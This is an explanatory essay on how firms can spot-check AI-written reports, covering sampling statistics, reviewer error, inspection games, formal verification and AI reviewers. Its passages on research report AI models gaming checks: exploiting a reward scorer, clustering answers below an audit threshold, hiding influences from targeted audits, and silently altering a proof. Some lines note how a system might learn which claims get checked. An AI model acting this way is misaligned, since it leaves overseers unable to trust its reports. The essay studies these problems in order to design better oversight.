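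### From a clean sample to a sound report

The first claim drawn is correct with probability 78/80. If it is, 77 of the remaining 79 claims are correct, and so on. The chance that all five are correct is therefore

78/80 × 77/79 × 76/78 × 75/77 × 74/76 = 0.878.

In general, if a report has *n* claims and *f* of them are wrong, a random sample of *b* claims misses every error with probability

*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*),

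where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. There is also a quick approximation. If the reviewer checks a share *s* of the report, each error escapes with probability 1 − *s*, so two errors both escape with a probability of about (1 − *s*)². Checking half the claims misses both about a quarter of the time.

But the committee wants to know how likely the report is to be sound, given that the sample was clean. If 100 reports are sound and another 100 contain two errors each, all the sound reports will pass a check of five claims, and so will about 88 of the faulty ones. Of the 188 that pass, 100 are sound, so a clean sample raises the probability that a report is sound from 50% to about 53%.

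Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call this probability the *predictive value of a pass*. If *p* is the chance that the report is sound before anyone checks it, Bayes' rule gives

predictive value of a pass = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The table applies this formula to an 80-claim report that is either sound or contains two errors.

| Claims checked, all correct | Chance of missing both errors | Predictive value if *p* = 25% | If *p* = 50% | If *p* = 75% |
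|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 28% | 53% | 77% |
| 10 | 76% | 30% | 57% | 80% |
| 20 | 56% | 37% | 64% | 84% |
| 40 | 25% | 57% | 80% | 92% |
| 53 | 11% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| 62 | 5% | 87% | 95% | 98% |

If the committee starts at 50% confidence, it needs 40 clean checks to reach 80% and 53 to reach 90%. After only five or ten checks, its confidence still depends mostly on the starting figure. The best source for that figure is the firm's record of how many of the system's earlier reports turned out to be sound. Fifty percent may be generous, since the leading systems of 2026 fully passed only a quarter to a third of the tasks on the strictest tests.

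The answer can be even less encouraging if the number of errors is uncertain. If the system gets each claim right 97.5% of the time, independently, the whole report is sound 13% of the time. After five clean checks the figure is 15% (0.975⁷⁵). Because the claims are independent, checking five provides no information about the other 75 and only rules out errors in those five. The committee would need 76 clean checks out of 80 to reach 90%.

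### Why longer reports are harder to check

If the system adds true claims to a report without correcting the false ones, the report becomes more likely to pass a check of fixed size, and the pass becomes weaker evidence. Bańka and Chudziak showed this with documents built from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims paired with text and tables that support or contradict them. Half the documents contained only supported claims, and the rest also contained a fixed number of false or unsupported ones. For each combination of settings, they built 1,000 documents of each type and simulated 20 checks per document.

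With five checks per document and two bad claims in each faulty one, lengthening the documents from 10 claims to 80 raised the pass rate of faulty documents from 22% to 88%. The predictive value of a pass, meaning the share of passing documents that were sound, fell from 82% to 53%. With five bad claims in each faulty document, the predictive value fell from 99.7% to 58%. Results on FEVER, a similar text-only collection, were almost identical. Length mattered much less when the number of bad claims grew with the document. When a fifth of a faulty document's claims were bad at every length, the predictive value fell only from 82% to 76%.

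The close match between these results and the formula was almost guaranteed, because the simulated reviewer knew the right label for every claim and sampled at random, as the formula assumes. The experiments confirm the arithmetic but don't test whether real reports and reviewers fit those assumptions. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they used no reports written by a language model and no human fact-checkers, and that real claims can differ in importance and have correlated errors.

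A firm should set the share of claims to check rather than a fixed number, because a rule of "ten checks per report" becomes weaker as reports get longer. In the example, a reviewer has to check half the claims to reach 80% confidence, whether the report has 10, 80 or 160. Bańka and Chudziak also suggest limiting the length of the output, which would help here too, provided the system cuts trivial claims and not warnings.

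### What zero errors can rule out

A firm that orders many reports can pool its spot checks and estimate the system's error rate. Suppose it checks *n* claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *r* and errors are independent, this happens with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

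The bound on the error rate is 1% after 300 clean checks, but 45% after only five. The exact calculation for the pump report is slightly different because the report has only 80 claims. Even so, if 35 of those claims were wrong, a sample of five would still be clean about 5% of the time.

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn competition mathematics problems into small programs, each of which generates new versions of a problem and computes their answers. In a November 2026 audit, six PhD-level auditors solved 209 of the new problems without seeing the code and found no errors. This gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate. The bound's main weakness is that it treats the 209 problems as independent.

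But the problems came from only 149 families, and problems in the same family share an answer program. An error in that program may well affect more than one problem, so if one answer is correct, another in the same family is more likely to be correct too. Cheng and colleagues therefore also counted each family once, which raises the bound to 2.0%. That figure is safer if errors within a family tend to occur together.

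The difference can be much larger in a business report. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 revenue figures that the system copied from four spreadsheets, and finds them all correct. Treating these as 20 independent checks gives an upper bound of 14% on the error rate. If the figures from one spreadsheet are always right or wrong together, the reviewer has effectively made only four checks, and the bound is 53%. The reviewer would learn more by checking one figure from each of 20 different sources.

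A bound also applies only to the kind of work the reviewers sampled. When Cheng and colleagues used the same method to make the problems harder, they had no known answers to test the programs against, and the auditors initially rejected 25% of 2,299 problems. Nobody could have predicted that rate from the 209 clean problems. Similarly, a clean record on reports about furniture makers is weak evidence about work on an insulin pump, and a clean record from the previous version of a model may not apply to the new one.

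Cheng and colleagues conclude that people can use new problems of the first kind without review. That is reasonable for a benchmark, where one bad problem in 70 does little harm. But a report with 80 claims and an error rate of 1.4% per claim would be entirely correct only 32% of the time.

### Reviewers who look at an error and miss it

So far we have assumed that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more realistic example, in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time. The chance of catching any particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%. Three yearly audits raise it to 69%, but only if each audit's result is independent of the others. An auditor who doesn't understand a control will probably miss the same fault every year.

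Experts in one study caught only 44% of planted errors, as the previous section described. The next table shows how such catch rates affect the predictive value of a pass, again starting from 50%. It assumes the firm investigates every objection and clears the false alarms, so a sound report always passes in the end.

| Claims checked | Reviewer catches every error | Catches 80% | Catches 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
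| 5 | 53% | 53% | 51% |
| 40 | 80% | 74% | 62% |
| 53 | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 80 | 100% | 96% | 76% |

A reviewer with a 44% catch rate who checks all 80 claims provides less assurance than a perfect one who checks 40. With small samples, the catch rate makes almost no difference because the reviewer rarely comes across an error. A firm that checks five claims per report should therefore check more of them before it looks for better reviewers. Once it checks most of the report, better reviewers are the only way to gain much more assurance.

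Reviewers may also make fewer checks than the firm thinks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers (Claude Sonnet 5.5) that could look up the figures in drafts about companies' financial statements. In one experiment, the true error rate was 30%, but the researchers told some reviewers it was 3%. Those reviewers made about seven fewer lookups per draft and missed more errors as a result. Being told the lower rate did not seem to make them worse at recognising an error. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, the reviewer corrected it.

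In another part of the study, reviewers made either no lookups or nine in 96% of reviews. They switched from nine to none as the error rate fell, at a point between 5% and 2%. If other reviewers behave like this, checking could stop almost completely once a system becomes fairly reliable, and a pass would then prove very little. The firm can guard against this by fixing the number of checks in advance and recording which sources the reviewer opened.

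### Spreading the checks across fields

The two errors in the pump report could both be in the same field, perhaps because the system is bad at patent law. If a reviewer draws ten claims at random from the whole report, there is a 42% chance that at least one of the five fields gets no check. Drawing two claims from each field, which statisticians call *stratified sampling*, prevents this.

However, checking two claims in each field hardly improves the odds of catching at least one of the two errors. If both are among the 16 patent claims, this stratified sample misses them 75.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for an ordinary sample of ten claims from the whole report. Stratifying helps more when a field has many errors. If eight of the 16 patent claims are wrong, the stratified sample misses all eight 23% of the time, compared with 33% for the ordinary sample.

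Ten checks in patent law alone would be certain to find at least one of those eight errors, since only eight of the claims there are right. But the committee would have to know which field to suspect, and if it chose engineering it would find none of them. A sensible compromise is to check two claims in each field, then every claim in any field where an error turns up, since the same weakness may have caused others there.

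The committee shouldn't read much into the results for a single field. If 12 of the 16 patent claims were wrong, two random checks would still find no errors 5% of the time. Sampling by field works best when a reviewer from each field checks that field's work. If an accountant approves two patent claims, they may be listed as checked in the firm's records even though they aren't much safer than before.

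The firm also needs to check links between fields, such as the forecast's reliance on the patent year, and can sample them separately as a sixth group.

### Checking what matters most

The formulas give a wrong patent year and a wrong office address the same weight. That is fine if the committee only wants to know how many claims are wrong. If it wants to avoid a bad purchase, it should make the most important claims more likely to be sampled. Financial auditors do something similar when they sample dollars instead of invoices, which makes a $100,000 invoice 100 times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one.

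Suppose ten of the 80 claims determine whether the purchase makes sense. A random sample of ten has a one-in-eight chance of including any particular one of them. The reviewer could instead check the ten deciding claims. If they are all correct, the committee can rely on the claims that matter most, but it has learned almost nothing about the other 70.

That can be a good trade, but someone has to decide which claims are important, and an error may make an important claim look unimportant. For example, if the report wrongly describes a software fault as cosmetic, a reviewer may leave it out of the ten. It is therefore worth also checking a random sample of the remaining 70 claims. If those claims contain a single error, checking ten of them would find it one time in seven.

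Experienced reviewers can also do better than chance by looking where an error seems likely. In *Counting the Bandages*, AI reviewers with a single lookup chose the line containing the error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. But the firm can't use such checks to estimate the error rate of the whole report, because the reviewer picked lines that looked suspicious. Only the random checks support the bounds above, so the firm should record the two kinds separately.

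### Omissions

No sample of the stated claims, however large, can reveal something that the report left out, such as a product recall.

*DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, tests AI on professional tax work. In one example, a client named Anna had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly advised that Anna would meet this condition on either date.

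GPT-6 Astra didn't mention that she would stop meeting the condition around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and a new one took another year, she could lose the tax break. Astra missed this deadline in all five of its attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 found it in all five. A reviewer who checked every statement in Astra's advice about the two dates would have found no error. Asking Astra again would probably not have revealed the omission either.

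Surge AI could detect the omission because tax experts had decided beforehand what good advice should contain. The same approach works for the pump report. Before reading it, each specialist can list the issues that any report on a pump maker should cover, such as recalls, patent disputes and the security of the wireless connection.

Reviewers can also sample the source documents instead of the report. They draw a document at random from the pump maker's files, decide whether it contains anything the committee ought to know, and check whether the report mentions it. If three of 200 documents refer to the recall, a reviewer who reads 40 at random has a 49% chance of finding at least one. Another case in Surge AI's benchmark shows why this could work. A company that services grain silos and similar structures believed it operated only in Alabama, but anyone who opened a log in its files could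 see that its crews worked in five states, which could affect where it owed tax.

Checking a sample of documents can't reveal a risk that none of the documents mentions. The reviewer must also be able to recognise a problem, which may take more expertise than checking a stated figure.

### Can spot checks prevent errors as well as find them?

A spot check may improve a report if its author expects the check, even if the check is weak evidence about the report. Similarly, ticket inspectors on a train don't need to catch every passenger without a ticket, because most people will buy one if they expect enough inspections.

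Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to make sure that someone follows the rules, and that person may gain by breaking them unnoticed. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the subject to arms control in the 1960s and survey its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental protection. The main difference from ordinary sampling is that the person under inspection can choose where to put the errors, so they may not be in random places.

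The ticket example comes from Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*. A passenger who cares only about money compares the fare with the expected fine. If the fare is €3 and the fine €60, travelling without a ticket stops paying once inspectors check more than one trip in 20. More generally, if breaking a rule brings a gain *G* when nobody notices and a penalty *S* when somebody does, it doesn't pay as long as

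chance of detection > *G* / (*G* + *S*).

Suppose a human wrote the pump report and was tempted to invent one figure to save an hour's work. Five random checks out of 80 would catch it 6.25% of the time, assuming the reviewer recognises it as invented. That would deter the author if the penalty were more than 15 times as bad as the saved hour is good, as losing a job surely is. So the same five checks that raise the committee's confidence from 50% to 53% could make invented figures much rarer. If the author invented ten figures, the checks would catch at least one half the time.

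Harsher penalties don't always reduce violations. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies a result called the *paradox of penalties* to AI systems and their auditors. If inspections take time or money and the inspector can choose how often to make them, a higher penalty leads the inspector to check less, and the violation rate stays the same. In laboratory experiments, people did inspect less when penalties were higher, but offenders also responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts.

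The inspector can avoid this problem by committing to an inspection rate and announcing it credibly. Avenhaus shows that this can make obeying the rules the best choice, even when careful inspections sometimes produce false alarms. The firm would decide in advance to check, say, 20% of the claims in every report, and keep doing so after a run of good ones.

### When this would work on an AI system

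Deterrence can only prevent faults that the author could have avoided. Avenhaus notes that some passengers without a ticket left their monthly pass at home. If an AI system misreads a patent because it doesn't know enough patent law, the prospect of a check won't make it read the patent correctly. That prospect might deter it from inventing sources or skipping calculations, because there it could have done the work properly.

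The penalty also has to affect the system's behaviour. The supplier may lose a customer over a rejected report, but the model doesn't change unless somebody uses the result to train it. Deterrence is therefore most plausible during training, when a failed check can reduce the reward that shapes the model.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested spot checks on a language model with fewer than two billion parameters. During training, an automatic scorer rewarded the model's answers, and the model learned to exploit the scorer's weaknesses, for example by adding unnecessary formatting. The researchers replaced randomly chosen scores with those of a better scorer and subtracted a penalty if the original score had been much too high. They made the penalty larger when checks were rarer, so that the expected penalty stayed the same.

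Frequent checks with small penalties worked best. When 20% of the answers were checked, judges preferred the trained model's answers to those of the untrained version 71.4% of the time. With checks on 2% and penalties ten times as large, the figure was 67.2%, hardly better than the 66.6% without any checks. This seems to be partly because rare, very large penalties let a few answers dominate the training. The judges were AI models, and much larger systems might respond differently, but the result is a reason not to rely on severe penalties for the occasional failure.

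The system must also be unable to tell which parts will be checked. In Munich, ticket inspectors cost about twice as much as they brought in from fines, and Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised them in time. An AI system could similarly learn to anticipate the checks if reviewers always check the executive summary, or every figure with a currency sign.

Wang and colleagues found a first hint of such behaviour. In one version of the experiment, they checked an answer only when two scorers disagreed about it by more than a fixed amount. Answers then fell just below that threshold 3.7% more often than expected, compared with 0.1% under random checks. The margin of error for the difference just includes zero, so this may be chance. The targeted checks still gave the best final result of any partial checking, at 73.1%. However, the model's changing behaviour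 raised the share of answers checked from the planned 5% to 8.2%.

Reviewers naturally look hardest at what a report emphasises, so its author has a reason to play down anything that might not survive scrutiny. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied this with models that had to say how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. The researchers could test each claim by changing that part of the question and seeing whether the answer changed. They could run only a few tests, and under one rule they concentrated them on the parts the model had called important.

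Such a rule penalises honest reports. With only three tests per part, the measured influence often differs from the true influence by chance, so even an accurate claim loses some points when researchers test it. Reporting that a part has no influence avoids the test. A simulated agent that maximised its score did this for 37% of the parts that mattered. When the tests no longer depended on the report, the agent was always truthful. Reserving 10% of the tests for random selection made it truthful about 98% of the time.

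Making 10% of the tests random was enough in this case because most parts of the questions either clearly mattered or clearly didn't, which leaves little room for chance. By the same formulas, if every part changed the answer half the time, honesty would beat hiding everything only if more than 25% of the tests were random. A firm should probably make a larger share of its tests random when checking claims that are hard to measure, such as the strength of a patent.

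Zhang and colleagues then gave five real language models the same choice. When the instructions listed the expected payoff of each option, the models almost always hid their influences under the first rule and reported them truthfully under random testing. When the instructions only described the rule, the models adapted far less. So telling a current model about the committee's spot checks may do little to deter it or to help it evade them. Training could change both, because it rewards any behavior that gets past the checks, even if the model hasn't inferred why it works.

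The simplest protection is to choose which claims to check at random after the system has delivered the report. The firm can then announce how many it will check without revealing which ones. It should also keep the results out of any training data that would show a pattern in the choice, and give every claim some chance of being chosen, including those in the appendix.

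## Can software and other AI systems do the checking?

Experts' time is expensive, so they spot-check a report and leave most of it unread. Software can check every claim of certain kinds, almost without error, and an AI reviewer can read all the rest. But software checks a claim only in the form someone has written for it, which may differ from what the author meant. AI reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes as the AI systems whose work they review.

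### What exact checks can settle

Software can check perhaps 30 of the pump report's 80 claims exactly. A spreadsheet can recalculate the revenue forecast. A text search can confirm that the regulator's guidance contains a sentence the report quotes. If the system wrote a program to model demand, the firm can test that program on inputs whose correct outputs the firm already knows. The strictest exact check is a *formal proof*, a mathematical argument written in a language so precise that a program can verify every step. Lean is a programming language made for this purpose.

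| Exact check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | The result follows from the inputs | Whether the inputs are right |
| Program tests | The program works on the cases tried | Whether it works on other cases |
| Quotation matching | The source contains these words | Whether they support the claim |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether it is the statement the author meant |

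If the report's two errors are equally likely to be in any of the 80 claims, exact checks on 30 of them will find at least one error 61% of the time. By the formula for spot checks, a clean result would raise the probability that the report is sound from 50% to 72%. The 72% is probably too high, because AI systems seem more likely to misread a patent than to get a sum wrong. If both errors are among the other 50 claims, repeating the exact checks will not find them.

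Even then, exact checks help the human reviewer, who can skip the 30 claims software has settled. Ten random checks among the remaining 50 claims miss both errors 64% of the time, compared with 76% for ten checks among all 80.

### Did the software check what the author meant?

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes three things in any check by software. The *claim* is what the author states. The *artefact* is what the software actually runs, such as a formula, a script or a formal theorem. The *verdict* is the result, such as "proof accepted". A well-tested tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but it does not ensure that the artefact matches the claim.

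Suppose the pump report claims that dangerous low-blood-sugar episodes fell by 38% during the trial. An AI system writes a script to recalculate this from the trial data, and the script also gives 38%. The software calculates correctly, but the script leaves out the patients who stopped using the pump. The fall is only 25% when they are included, so the report's claim is wrong.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, produced a mismatch of this kind with school algebra. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof. The flawed proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without flagging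 the change, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who took this as confirmation of the original proof would have approved a wrong argument.

Eigner and colleagues call an artefact *statement-faithful* if it establishes the same claim, including every condition and quantity, and *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's reasoning. The algebra example is only statement-faithful. That would be enough for a committee that only wants to know whether a figure is right, but not for an engineer who plans to reuse the reasoning on the next pump.

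The same problem turned up in a famous result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found differences. For example, one estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean estimates need five and so prove something weaker. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

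Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem can be true and formally proved while the proof people are reading remains unchecked.

Bastounis and colleagues also show that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case. They prove that this is harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no computer can do in general. The result rules out a program that certifies every translation, but a mathematician may still be able to confirm that one particular Lean statement means what the paper says.

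### A procedure for checking the translation

Eigner and colleagues propose a way to look for such mismatches in any field that has suitable software. It begins with a fixed list of claims in the author's own words, so that the AI system can't later replace a hard claim with an easier one. Several tools then check each claim. The reasons for trusting them should differ. For example, one might use formal proof and another numerical approximation. The AI system writes each tool's input from the original wording, never from another tool's code, because copying would carry one misreading into every check.

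Next, the AI system turns each artefact back into a plain sentence. If the claim is about all numbers and the sentence reads "the code checks the identity for *a* = 2, *b* = 3 only", anyone can see that the check is too narrow. An auditor, human or AI, compares these sentences with the claims and changes one detail at a time to see whether the result changes. In the pump trial, the auditor could alter the data for patients who stopped using the pump. If the script still gave 38%, it evidently wasn't using those patients' data.

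A person makes the remaining decisions: what the claims are, which reading of an ambiguous claim the author intended, what to do about each mismatch, and whether to accept the outcome. The procedure also includes a record of whether the person or the AI system made each decision.

Eigner and colleagues tested software checking on two small claims. One was that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ for non-negative *x* is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded. The AI system detected this ambiguity, which only the claim's author can resolve, and tested both readings. Wolfram Language and Lean refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB was inconclusive on both.

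The other claim was that 6 always divides *n*³ − *n*. All three tools confirmed it, but MATLAB's confirmation relied on a step written only as a code comment, which MATLAB could not check. Turning the code back into a sentence exposed the missing step.

Eigner and colleagues demonstrated their procedure on two claims and have not measured how many mismatches it finds or how long it takes. They also didn't run the audit on the example. One AI system wrote the input for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way three times, and their results would still have matched. The procedure also does little for claims that no software can express, such as those about the strength of a patent.

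### What mathematicians found in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, more than the relevant experts could read in months. The manuscripts were grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

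The first errors were found within a day of release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions. Accounts differ on who found the wrong sign. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

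Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that counts only the fatal errors somebody had found when hardly anybody had read the manuscripts, so it is not the error rate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics, so the 14 revisions aren't especially alarming.

Outside mathematicians have since checked only a small part of the collection:

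- Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).
- Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof.
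- Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, welcomed the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which simplifies his own work. But in late November nobody had verified it, and he doubted that anyone understood it, as 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays from the Financial Times.

The quality of the writing also affects how quickly experts can check the rest. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he saw cited other people's work better.

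The Lean proofs have greatly reduced the remaining work but not eliminated it. To trust a theorem with a formal proof, a mathematician can skip the proof but still needs to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI was more cautious with a result it announced on 26 October, about the foundations of the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. Five physicists will decide what happens to the 1,147-page proof, and they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. This keeps a possible error from spreading, but nobody else can check the proof until it is released.

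### When the test is wrong

An exact check can also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. An AI system writes a fix for each, and the benchmark runs tests to check whether the fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. In another audit in 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, are broken.

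The 59.4% is high partly because OpenAI looked at cases where models had failed. Suppose a set of tests wrongly rejects 16% of correct solutions and never accepts a wrong one. If a system is right half the time, 58 of every 100 solutions fail the tests, and 50 of those are actually wrong. If the system is right 95% of the time, about 20 solutions fail and only five are actually wrong, so most of the failures are false alarms. With the same faulty tests, a failure is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong solution when the system is better.

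Tests can also be too lenient. Eigner and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers made a standard programming benchmark's tests more thorough, and a substantial share of the solutions that had passed then failed. Auditing only the solutions that fail would not reveal this problem, so a firm that relies on automatic tests should also have a person examine some of those that pass.

### Grading against a list

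AI reviewers can examine claims that have no exact test. The most common method is *rubric grading*, in which an expert writes a list of criteria and the AI reviewer decides whether the work meets each one. For a report on a pump maker, one criterion might be that the report mentions every recall in the past five years.

AI systems can check work well in specialist fields. For *HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025), 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. The AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) tests whether AI systems can reproduce published AI research. Its best AI grader scored 0.83 when compared with human experts, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. On GDPval, the agreement between OpenAI's automatic grader and human experts was within five points of the agreement between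 the experts.

In all of these cases, experts had done much of the work beforehand. An AI reviewer with a rubric doesn't have to work out what matters, so it needs less expertise than the person who wrote the rubric. The firm can write rubrics for the issues that every pump report should cover, but not for a problem that nobody has foreseen. An AI reviewer that agrees well with experts about one system's work may also agree with them less about the next system's. The Center for AI Safety found this when its automatic judge accepted far too much of the newer models' freelance work.

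### Written critiques

An AI reviewer can instead write a *critique*, a list of the problems it has found. Confirming a problem that someone has pointed out is often much easier than finding it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise computer code. When the code contained naturally occurring AI errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

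Two recent examples from mathematics show that a critique is more useful when it gives the exact location of a suspected error. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they were concerned about the translation of one lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper. In less than four minutes, it identified the four-versus-five mismatch and gave the page and the lines of code, so anyone with the right training could check them. They had told it where to look, so this doesn't show that it would have found the mismatch by itself. Melissa Lee of Monash University asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's October results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination", as she recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). An expert would have to check the whole proof to find out whether that is right.

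The firm should therefore require an AI reviewer to say exactly which claim is wrong and what evidence would prove it. That makes false alarms easy to dismiss. The firm still has to decide which objections are serious, and AI reviewers did this badly when Kirgis and colleagues tested them on two AI-written research papers.

### Debate between models

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to attack, because the opponent needs to expose only one weak step.

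*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early experiment in which judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, after following a debate between two models that could. Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% without a debate to 88% with one, and AI judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because more persuasive debaters might also have been better at misleading people.

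However, the debaters could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that really appeared in it, so the judges could check part of the evidence exactly. No single text establishes whether a regulator will approve the company's next pump, so the judge of a debate about that could verify much less.

Experiments on AI debate in 2025 gave mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues had people judge factual claims about Covid-19. Those who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides did about 10% better than those advised by one. But in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, reading an argument for each answer made no significant difference to overall accuracy. This was a weak form of debate, because it had no rebuttals.

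For cross-field work, debate could be most useful for finding the claim on which a disagreement depends. One system might argue that the pump maker's development costs are an asset, and the other that they are not. If their disagreement depends on whether approval is likely, the committee knows that it needs a regulatory specialist. But debate won't expose an error that both systems make, such as using the wrong patent year.

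### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models share mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard called Helm. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

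Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did models that were more accurate. On the second leaderboard, the analysis implies that when two average models both get a question wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 54% of the time if they share a developer and basic architecture, and about 40% of the time if they are unrelated. So choosing a reviewer from another company helps, but agreement would still be far above the 13% expected by chance. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

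These shared errors distort an AI reviewer's grades. If the reviewer compares answers with its own, it will approve wrong answers that match and reject right answers that don't. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated better ones. A firm that uses an older model to review a newer one can expect some of the objections to be the reviewer's own mistakes.

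Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI models judge other models' answers to hard questions in 14 subject areas without an answer key. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which has known answers, the Llama model answered 51% correctly and the small Qwen model 41%.

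To find out whether this was part of a pattern, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reward two models for both being good. They used

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would have. If two models should agree on 68% of questions by chance and actually agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and this remained true after adjusting for how accurate those models really were.

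Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explains little of this, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and older models, so their percentages don't apply directly to a 2026 model reading a report. But if the trend has continued, today's models share more of their errors than the models in these studies did.

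### What shared blind spots cost

If an AI reviewer misses 20% of errors and its mistakes are independent of the author's, 20 out of 100 errors will get through. A second reviewer with the same miss rate, independent of both, would reduce this to four.

Now suppose that half of the 100 errors come from blind spots that the author and the reviewer share. The reviewer misses all 50 of these and 20% of the other 50, so it misses 60 in total. A second copy of the reviewer reduces the number of missed errors to 52 and a third reduces it to just over 50, but adding more copies can never bring it below 50.

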